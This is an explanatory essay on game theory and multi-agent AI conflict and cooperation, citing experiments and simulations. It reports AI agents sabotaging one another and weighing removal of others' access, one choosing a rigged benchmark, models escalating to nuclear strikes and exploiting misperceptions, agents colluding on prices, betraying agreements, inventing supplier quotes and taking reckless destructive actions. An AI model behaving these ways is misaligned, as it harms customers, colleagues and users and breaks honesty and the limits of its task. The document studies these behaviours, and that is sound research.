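An agent running on Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same class, considered taking away the other agents' access. It called this "very aggressive" and worried about harming real colleagues, but it also thought that endless fighting might make the system unusable. Like a nervous player in the Stag Hunt, the agent considered attacking because it expected the others to keep fighting if it held back, and its reasoning shows no wish to hurt anyone.

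Because all three agents had access to the fourth machine, each could also gain an advantage by striking first. An agent that locked the others out first could prevent them from doing the same to it. Separate permissions for each agent, or a rule that no agent could change another's access, would have reduced this advantage without changing any agent's goals.

### How the agents made peace

Agents usually stopped fighting after realising that the others had incompatible instructions and were not hostile. They left messages in the code's records or in text files, apologised for their malicious behaviour, and removed the harmful programs. They also explained the problem and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity", while it had "behaved badly".

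Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 rarely got that far. Anthropic's explanation is that they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do, and so escalated to carry out their own instructions. If that is right, understanding the other agents better made these disputes easier to settle. It would not help with an agent that already understood its rivals and expected to gain by removing them.

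Understanding one another didn't remove the conflict either, because the back end could be in only one of the three languages at a time. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a contest in which each would build its version, then they would measure each version's performance and make the best one official. Rivals have used lotteries in a similar way to allocate things that can't be split, but here the agents could influence their odds.

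One agent, whose language was Rust, deliberately looked for a test that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and in one of its notes it warned itself not to look as if it was shopping for a convenient measure. Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the codebase.

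The losers may have had good reasons to accept a biased test. Suppose each agent would have a one-third chance in a fair contest, but the test that Rust's agent chose gives Rust an 80 percent chance and the others 10 percent each. If endless fighting would leave no version working, a 10 percent chance is still better than none. A neutral third party could have chosen a fairer test just as easily.

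The losers could have started fighting again when they saw the result, but they kept their word. This meant abandoning what their users had asked for because of a deal that only the agents had made. The users would have been better off with a truce in which the agents stopped and asked a human to choose.

### What the turf war can show

TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* points out that the experimenters deliberately set the agents up to conflict. The word "paranoid" is only half right, because the agents correctly saw that others were undoing their work but misjudged why. An agent that doesn't know about the others' instructions has no innocent explanation when its changes keep disappearing, so it overestimates the probability of malice, just as an agent does when it thinks peaceful strangers rarely arm themselves.

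It is hard to tell how much of the sabotage came from this mistake and how much from the incompatible instructions. Anthropic doesn't describe a version in which the agents knew about one another from the start, or one in which their tasks were compatible but they didn't know it. Ignorance would be the main cause if the sabotage disappeared in the first version, and conflicting goals would be the main cause if it disappeared only in the second.

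Another reason for caution is that the agents were identical copies. Anthropic found in other tests that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. Three copies may all suspect malice at the same moment and be equally ready to accept a truce. A Mythos 5 agent might do much worse than 98 percent if it offered peace to a model less likely to accept it.

These are reasons not to use the results to estimate how often agents fight at work, but Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing related behaviour in real deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

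Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The company raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Both ratings are about the risk of very serious harm, so fights that ruin a day's programming could be common without affecting the ratings much.

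Making agents less suspicious would not fully solve the problem, because they can also be too trusting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

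More suspicion overall would have helped those agents but made the turf war worse. People solve this problem partly by trusting some sources more than others, and partly through institutions, such as courts and markets, that penalize deception. Agents that meet for the first time on a shared machine have no record of each other's conduct and nobody to complain to.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

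Payne, of King's College London, studied misread intentions in a setting where mistakes would be far worse. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted what the other side would do. It then stated an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the stated intention.

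The simulation also included accidents. When a side took an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only that side knew about the accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, about what one would expect in games with many nuclear-level actions. If each action has a 10 percent chance of an accident, 20 of them give an 88 percent chance of at least one.

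An accident of this kind makes a side look more aggressive than it is, and the models sometimes decided to exploit that impression rather than correct it. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to use this to hold on to its gains. An agent that benefits from seeming reckless has no reason to clear up the misunderstanding, so the danger to both sides remains.

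Recognising a spiral didn't reliably stop one either. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude noticed that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In a game against a copy of itself, it recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply, arguing that if it backed down, every rival in the world would learn that pressure worked.

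The models also misjudged each other in different ways. On a scale where full nuclear war is 1,000, Gemini expected opponents to act 55 points more aggressively than they did, on average. GPT-5.2 expected them to act 43 points less aggressively than they did, and Claude was almost unbiased, with an average error of 6 points. Fear doesn't seem to have been the main cause of escalation. Gemini should have shown its effect most clearly, and it did escalate unpredictably, but Claude escalated just as far with much better predictions.

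Claude often seems to have escalated because it expected its opponent to give way. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and then did, and the other models learned that they could safely push further. This reassurance made aggression more attractive, as it does in the game of Chicken.

Threats did not work much better, and gave the other side a reason to go further more often than they frightened it into stopping. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe its next move. It did so 18 percent of the time after the use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) or anything more extreme.

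### What the 95 percent counts

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 percent of games (20 of 21). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games too. This does not mean that 95 percent of the games ended in full nuclear war.

The exception to the second count was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signals. The table below gives the shares by model. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

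| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes, or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% (12 of 14) | 64% (9) | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% (11) | 29% (4) | 7% (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% (9) | 36% (5) | 14% (2) |

Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one of the three cases where it occurred, and the other two were accidents. In one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 held back for most of the game, then ordered a large set of tactical strikes on the nineteenth turn that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The software turned these strikes into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because of GPT-5.2's record of restraint, so it wrongly feared its opponent too little.

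These results are still alarming. The models treated tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of achieving their goals, and strategic war as the outcome to avoid. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that models may lack the visceral horror that restrains people, but also notes that 80 years may be too short to show how strong human restraint is.

### Why deadlines mattered

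Nine of the games had no explicit deadline, although they stopped after 40 turns. The other 12 had a time limit in the scenario.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in turns | 21.6 | 11.1 |
| Claude's wins and losses | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2's wins and losses | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini's wins and losses | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2's median highest action (out of 1,000) | 175 | 900 |

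GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

A deadline can change the best action even if nothing else about a game changes. Suppose a losing side has a 10 percent chance of recovering on each turn it waits, and a 40 percent chance of winning if it launches a nuclear strike. If it is in no danger of being knocked out before the deadline, it should wait on every turn but the last. With two turns left, waiting and then striking wins 46 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for striking at once. On the last turn, striking is better because waiting has only a 10 percent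 chance of success. Without a deadline, the side could keep waiting until it recovered, so it would never need to strike.

This fits the timing in Payne's games. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit, including two that ended exactly at the limit with nuclear strikes. An agent that has looked peaceful for a long time may have been peaceful only because it still had time to wait. Its opponents would be wrong to treat its record as evidence of what it will do when time runs out.

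Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline was part of a scenario. GPT-5.2's games with deadlines included ones about the survival of its regime and fear of a first strike, while those without deadlines were mostly about alliances and shifts in power. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline itself contributed.

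### Role-play, prompts and the rules of the game

The prompts may have encouraged the models to play characters from the Cold War. One leader was a young president who worried about looking weak, and the other was an ambitious party veteran who liked dramatic gestures. The president's briefing described the veteran's tolerance for risk as "dangerously high". In at least one scenario, one side was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude gave this as a reason to press its advantage.

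Payne calls this a legitimate criticism and gives three answers. A recognisable setting lets models apply strategic knowledge. Each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in both roles. Finally, the same prompts led to very different behaviour, from GPT-5.2's long restraint to Gemini's deliberate choice of nuclear war.

The last two answers are good evidence that the models have different dispositions. They don't show how aggressive any model would be without the prompts, because every model received the same push. Wording can matter a great deal in such tests. In Masumori and Ikegami's survival experiment, GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt called the situation a game.

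The comparison between models is also weaker for games in which a model played against itself. Two Claudes escalated to nuclear weapons by turn 4, and one defeated the other on turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 kept the peace for 40 turns. Payne takes the first result as evidence that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. But the Claudes were playing a rising power against a declining one, and the copies of GPT-5.2 were in a dispute about an alliance, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference.

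The rules encouraged escalation more directly than the prompts did. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, though the rules restricted the effect of strategic threats. A side won outright when it was five points ahead. If one side expected the other to use conventional forces, it could gain territory by using nuclear weapons, and if it expected nuclear weapons, it had to match them to avoid losing ground. Both greed and fear therefore favored a more extreme action than the one expected from the opponent.

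These rules also help explain the result that Payne found most puzzling. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which models did 45 times, in 6.9 percent of their choices. Payne wonders whether training makes it hard for models to give in, or whether they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Both are possible, but a concession also widened the gap between the two sides' actions, so a model that conceded would lose territory and gain nothing unless the concession changed what its opponent did next.

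Peace had no comparable reward. If both sides returned to the starting line, they avoided damage to their forces, but neither gained the territory that decided who won. Payne assumed that the models would care about the security of their states but did not make this explicit in the code. Cooperation was therefore harder than in the Stag Hunt, where two peaceful agents each get their best possible result. A version that scored each side on how much of its country survived would better test whether these models fight when they have something to lose.

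## How repeated dealings sustain cooperation, including collusion

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back while it had plenty of time and struck when a deadline was close. Repeated games help explain why time can matter. An agent that will deal with the same partner again has something to lose by defecting now, because the partner can respond later. This can make cooperation the best choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

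### How much the future has to matter

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate (R), 1 each if both defect (P), and 4 for a lone defector (T), whose partner gets 0 (S). Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, an agent can expect:

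- R + δR + δ²R + ... = R / (1 − δ) if it always cooperates;
- T + δP + δ²P + ... = T + δP / (1 − δ) if it defects now.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For these payoffs, the limit is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 13. With a discount factor of 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25, so the agent defects.

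The discount factor can represent uncertainty as well as impatience. An agent that cares equally about every round, but knows there is a 10 percent chance after each one that the game will end, should use a discount factor of 0.9. Two agents that expect many more dealings therefore have a strong reason to remain peaceful, even without goodwill, a court or any way to read each other's programs. Each only has to see what the other did and be able to respond.

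### Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger is simple to analyze, but a single defection ends cooperation for good. To find out which strategies work well in practice, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two computer tournaments around 1980. A program called tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It can't outscore its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than its partner. It won because it got many different programs to cooperate with it, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other.

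Tit for tat's success depends on who else is playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran new tournaments with ten classic strategies and some language models, and let the more successful players multiply. In two tournaments where matches tended to be long, tit for tat ended with the same two places out of 24 that it started with. In one, a program that guessed its opponent's strategy and chose the best reply grew from two copies to seven. In the other, a program that repeated its last move after a good result and changed it after a bad one grew to six.

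### What weakens the threat of retaliation

A known last round can undo cooperation in every round. If both agents know that the tenth round is the last, neither risks later retaliation by defecting in it. Since both will then defect in the tenth round whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The condition above assumes that there is always some chance of another round.

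Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. If two agents follow grim trigger and each defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds, their cooperation has a 63 percent chance of ending for good within 50 rounds. Tit for tat does better, but a single accident makes the two agents take turns defecting, so each averages 2 points per round rather than 3. The same kind of retaliation can begin when an agent misreads innocent behaviour as an attack, as agents did in Anthropic's turf war.

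Agents can stop the echo by sometimes forgiving. One version of tit for tat in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments cooperated after 10 percent of its opponent's defections. With the payoffs used here, a player loses 1 point by cooperating, whatever its partner does, and gains 3 points when its partner cooperates. If the partner forgives a share g of defections, a player that defects gains 1 point now and loses an average of 3 × (1 − g) points in the next round. If the agents expect to keep dealing with each other and have a discount factor of 0.9, an agent could forgive up to 63 percent of defections before its partner would benefit from exploiting it.

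Retaliation also requires agents to know whom they are dealing with. Suppose an agent has only a 20 percent chance of meeting the same partner in the next round, and otherwise meets a stranger who knows nothing about it. Even if it values all rounds equally, its effective discount factor is 0.2, because only the same partner can respond to what it does now. That is below the one third needed to sustain cooperation, so it defects. A shared record of past conduct would help, but not if an agent with a bad record could return under a new name.

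### When an agent can remove its partner

The victim also has to survive long enough to retaliate. If defecting removes the other agent permanently and the attacker gets V in every later round, an agent will cooperate only if δ is at least (T − R) / (T − V). If V is 2, the minimum δ rises from one third to one half. If V is 3 or more, the agent does at least as well alone as by cooperating, so it attacks however patient it is.

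Patience can even give an agent a reason to attack. Suppose an agent gets 3 in every round of peace. Attacking takes effort, so the agent gets only 2 in the round when it attacks, but it gets 3.5 in every later round. It then does better by attacking whenever its discount factor is above two thirds.

The agents in Gathering faced a choice like this, and the more patient ones fired more often. The agents chose each action from what they could see at that moment and didn't remember how the other had behaved, so they couldn't make their own restraint depend on the other's. An agent that treats peaceful and aggressive partners alike gives its partner no reason to be peaceful, so patience can't support cooperation. The same lack of memory meant that patience gave the wolves in Wolfpack no additional reason to hunt together, though it doesn't explain why the more patient wolves did so less.

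### Cooperation is only one possible result

Repeated dealings make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

The folk theorem is a more general result, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published a proof. Roughly, it says that if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it can be an equilibrium outcome, but so can many worse arrangements.

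Suppose A announces that it will defect in every second round, that B must always cooperate, and that if B ever defects, A will defect forever. If B obeys, A averages 3.5 per round and B averages 1.5, still more than the 1 B would get by refusing. B does best to obey if its discount factor is at least about 0.77. The threat that protects a fair deal can therefore also enforce an unfair one, and B is more willing to accept it the more patient B is. B could make a similar threat first, so the outcome may depend on who commits sooner or on what both expect.

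### Language models in repeated games

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested whether language models respond to the chance of another round. They gave the models this probability, the payoffs and the history of the match, and asked them to maximise their total score. A lone defector got 5 points rather than 4, so the discount factor needed for cooperation was (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Discount factor | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
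|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Much as the condition predicts, Gemini mostly cooperated in the first two cases and almost never in the third, where the discount factor was too low to sustain cooperation. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more in the third case, where it had the least reason to, and its copies had disappeared by the third phase of that tournament, while Gemini's grew from 2 to 16. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless, but the same disposition made it a good partner in long matches. In the short matches, Gemini succeeded only relative to its opponents, averaging 2.21 points per move when they could all have earned 3 by cooperating.

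In a later tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, Gemini and GPT-4o mini faced each other, Claude 3 Haiku and two simple programs. All three models cooperated more than 92 percent of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences between tournaments mean little, but a fall from 77 to 2 percent is too large to dismiss.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and told them how many rounds each game would last. In cooperation games, such as versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

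The models treated the tenth and last round differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and at least 54 percent of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini may have cooperated in the first nine rounds to build trust it could exploit at the end, and Affonso notes that its explanations switched in the tenth from words like "trust" to words like "defect". Claude gave up points by cooperating in the last round. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have reasoned backward from the end.

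Claude wasn't easy to exploit, though, because it cooperated after 93 percent of its opponent's cooperative moves and after only 4.5 percent of defections, which is close to tit for tat. Some of its opponents always defected, which probably explains part of its lower cooperation in the last round. GPT-5 Nano cooperated after only 2 percent of cooperative moves, so its partners could do almost nothing to encourage it to cooperate.

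Affonso's ranking of the models is less certain than these patterns. Most of the larger models played only fixed strategies, once each, while the smaller ones also played each other. Some of the differences between large and small models could therefore come from having faced different opponents.

Better incentives don't always produce cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven open models in four social dilemmas, and the models knew there was a 99 percent chance of another round with the same players. The paper varied how much of the history they could see, from none to the last 80 rounds, and found that seeing more of it reduced cooperation. An agent needs some memory to retaliate, but one that keeps returning to old defections may never forgive them.

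### Whether more intelligent players cooperate more

Experiments with people suggest that intelligence can help sustain cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, separated people with higher and lower intelligence test scores and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. The higher-scoring groups cooperated much more in the long run. The effect was strong in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players had to weigh a short-run gain against a long-run loss.

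Payne and Alloui-Cros found something similar in Gemini. When matches had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85 percent. When the chance was 25 percent, the figures were 47 and 77 percent. But when matches were likely to end too soon for future rounds to matter, the newer model nearly always defected. It seems to have been better at identifying whether cooperation or defection would bring the better result.

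Newer models aren't consistently more cooperative than older ones. In Affonso's tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6 percent, while Google's newer models cooperated more than its older ones. Language models can also be poor substitutes for people in such studies. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five small open models all cooperated at different rates than people did, whether they kept the same partner or changed partners between rounds.

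### When cooperation harms someone else

Customers usually benefit when sellers can't cooperate. Suppose several sellers buy the same product at the same wholesale price, and customers buy from whichever seller is cheapest. If one charges much more than it pays, another can take all its customers by charging slightly less. The sellers would earn more by agreeing to keep prices high, but each would then be tempted to undercut the others. Repeated dealings help sellers overcome this social dilemma, at their customers' expense.

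Suppose n sellers agree on a price that gives them a total profit of M per round, which they share equally. A seller that undercuts the rest by a tiny amount gets nearly all of M in that round. The others then cut their own prices down to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if:

(M / n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This is the earlier condition, with M as the payoff for defecting alone, M / n for cooperating and 0 for mutual defection. More sellers make collusion harder, because each gives up a larger share of the market by not undercutting.

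The others may also take some time to notice a price cut. If they take k rounds to respond, the cheat keeps the whole profit for that long, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The last column shows the largest k that meets this condition when the discount factor is 0.99.

| Sellers | Smallest discount factor if the others respond in the next round | Longest a price cut can last without breaking the agreement, when δ is 0.99 |
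|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 68 rounds |
| 3 | 0.67 | 40 rounds |
| 8 | 0.875 | 13 rounds |
| 50 | 0.98 | 2 rounds |

Software agents could meet these conditions easily. If they change prices every day and discount profits by 5 percent a year, the discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9999. In theory, that is high enough to sustain collusion among more than 7,000 sellers, though problems such as new competitors, secret discounts and disagreement about what price to charge would arise before the group got that large.

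Anthropic tested this kind of market in August 2026 with three to eight agents. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to discuss who would sell what.

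The agents still colluded without any direct communication. They matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, so a regulator who looked only for secret messages would have missed the agreement. Such a list lets customers find the cheapest seller, but it also lets sellers detect a price cut at once, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

Price-fixing is less violent than shooting a rival, but the harm is intentional by Ward and colleagues' test. The sellers intend their customers to pay more, because they would have no reason to keep prices high if customers didn't pay them. Customers who can buy elsewhere can avoid some of the harm, but they have no good way to refuse if every seller of something they need joins the agreement.

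### Why similar agents defected together

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate. This time, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, though not necessarily from the start. This greatly reduced their rewards.

Both results fit Anthropic's finding that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. A group of people might include someone who would hold out for cooperation or break the price agreement, but a group of near-identical agents may have no such member.

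The defection is also odd because the agents were similar. If each agent had realised that the others would do whatever it did, it would have had to choose between 3 for everyone and 1 for everyone in a game with the payoffs used here. The agents did not use their similarity in this way, although they could talk to one another. Anthropic doesn't report whether they knew which round would be the last, so they may have defected because they reasoned backward from the end, but this is not established.

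Markets with more varied agents may be more competitive. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* cites Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that price collusion weakens when agents differ as much as they typically do in real use. Eight copies of one model may therefore not behave as eight companies' agents would.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Will Anderson, 2026) describes the difficulty of building agents that work well together without secretly colluding, and that resist exploitation without starting unnecessary fights. Making an agent more or less cooperative in every situation can't achieve all of this, because the agent also has to recognise whom its cooperation would harm.

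### Cartels among vending machines

Longer business simulations show both collusion and betrayal. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices and can email the others. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* examined 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations. The agents' instructions were to run a profitable business and didn't mention deception or collusion.

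The study classified 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained threats, manipulation, collusion or false claims. Most of these contained false claims, and only about a fifth (less than 3 percent of all the emails) involved collusion. In one of the collusive emails, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a rival running on Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for ordinary items and $3.00 for water. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes another case in which Opus 4.6 proposed common prices and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked".

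Agents also responded to how others treated them. When at least one of a partner's last five emails was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high. Tit for tat depends on responding in kind, but here that could also spread misconduct from one agent to another. Some of the misaligned replies may simply have accepted an offer to fix prices.

The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10 percent every 30 days, although one might expect misconduct to increase toward the end of the year, when less future business is at stake. The failure of some of the worse-behaved businesses can't fully explain the decline, because it also appeared within individual agents' emails. Agents might have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine, but the study couldn't establish the cause.

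In another simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement it had proposed, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. It competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, promising that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. Once they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

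Sol cut its price by one cent per bottle to try to take its rivals' customers. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. Sol would make $65 a day by keeping the agreement and $192 on the day it undercut the others. If the others responded the next day and all profits disappeared, the profits Sol missed would cancel out its extra $127 in about two days. Cheating would be a mistake if the agreement could have lasted for months, but a good choice if it would have ended anyway when the current stock sold out.

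Other models besides Sol also broke agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but it later proposed similar schemes in the simulation, where nobody enforced the law.

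Models from the same company have colluded at different rates. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in separate business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan is closer to coercion than to an ordinary cartel, because it aims to take away the competitor's ability to refuse.

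In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 suggested a price-fixing scheme or went along with one in every arena game it played, six in total. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding roughly thirty times during its tests but decided against it every time. Opus 5.5 still invented price quotes to get better terms from suppliers and refused to refund customers. The two models faced different rivals, which may account for part of the change, but Opus 5.5 repeatedly turned down chances to fix prices while trying to make as much money as it could.

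## What training puts into an agent's goals

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were both trying to make money from vending machines, but Opus 5 fixed prices and Opus 5.5 refused to. The difference may come from what training led them to value. In a simple game, changing only the reward can greatly change how agents behave.

### One hunt under three reward rules

A developer could reward an agent in the Stag Hunt for its own points, for its lead over the other hunter, or for their combined points.

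| The agent's reward | Stays, other stays | Deserts, other stays | Stays, other deserts | Deserts, other deserts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Do what the other does |
| Lead over the other | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | Always desert |
| Total for both | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Always stay |

The rows differ in what the agent is rewarded for, while the woods, the animals and the other hunter's options stay the same. When two agents are each rewarded for their own points, the game has two equilibria, one peaceful and one not. An agent rewarded for its lead over the other hunter always deserts, as a hostile player would. If the reward is the two hunters' total points, staying is the best choice whatever the other hunter does.

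Most rules lie between these. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gets 3 + 3w by cooperating with a cooperator and 4 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases when w is above 1/3. This agrees with what Willis and colleagues found, because a player who keeps three quarters of its own payoff and receives a quarter of the other's values the other's payoff a third as much as its own.

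In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, an agent cooperates whatever the other does only if it gives the other's payoff a weight above 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, it always deserts if that weight is below −1/4, so even mild hostility rules out a peaceful equilibrium.

These thresholds are sharp. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a weight of 0.3 defects as reliably as one that cares nothing for the other player, while one with a weight of 0.35 always cooperates. An agent may therefore have some concern for others and still act as if it had none, though a slight increase in that concern may reverse its behavior.

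### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a different kind of concern for others. They adapted a formula that economists use to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two agents, it is:

reward = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the agent itself is ahead)

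The number α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt. Suppose both are 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone defector is 4 points ahead, so guilt lowers its reward from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A lone cooperator is 4 points behind, so envy lowers its reward from 0 to −2. Guilt has removed greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator, but envy has increased fear, the incentive to defect against a defector. The result is a Stag Hunt, in which each agent cooperates only if it trusts the other to cooperate.

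Groups of five agents played early versions of the orchard and river-cleaning games that Guo and colleagues later gave to language models. Guilt led agents to clean more. Envy helped in the orchard, where agents could fine each other, because envious agents fined those that took too much.

These were small networks that learned each game from scratch. Guo and colleagues' language models had no such formula and had to rely on what they had learned earlier. Gallego got a language model to produce a peaceful program by including equality and peace in the feedback. But every version of this method requires someone to measure how well others are doing, which is easy in a game that keeps score and much harder when an office assistant's choices affect people it has no information about.

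### How competition could select for spite

Developers sometimes select agents by making them compete, which can reward agents for outscoring others even if nobody intended it. Suppose a developer has agents play the Stag Hunt in pairs and copies only those that outscore their partners. An agent that deserts a cooperating partner outscores it 3 to 0, while two agents that cooperate tie at 4, so neither gets copied. Even tit for tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, would disappear under this rule because it never outscores its partner.

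Hurting a rival helps an agent most in small groups. Suppose an agent can spend 1 point to destroy 5 of a rival's points, and the developer keeps the agents that are furthest ahead of the others' average. With two rivals, the attack lowers their average by 2.5, so after the 1-point cost the attacker's lead grows by 1.5. With ten rivals, their average falls by only 0.5, so the attacker's lead shrinks by 0.5. The attack is worthwhile only when there are fewer than five rivals.

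An agent trained to beat opponents might just want to finish first, or it might want others to do badly. These two kinds of agent would behave alike in most contests, but once victory was certain, only the spiteful one would have a reason to keep attacking. Chess programs have long trained by trying to beat opponents, and they harm nobody because they can only move pieces. An agent with access to other people's computers could do much more harm if it had learned to weaken its rivals.

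### Why reward may not become the goal

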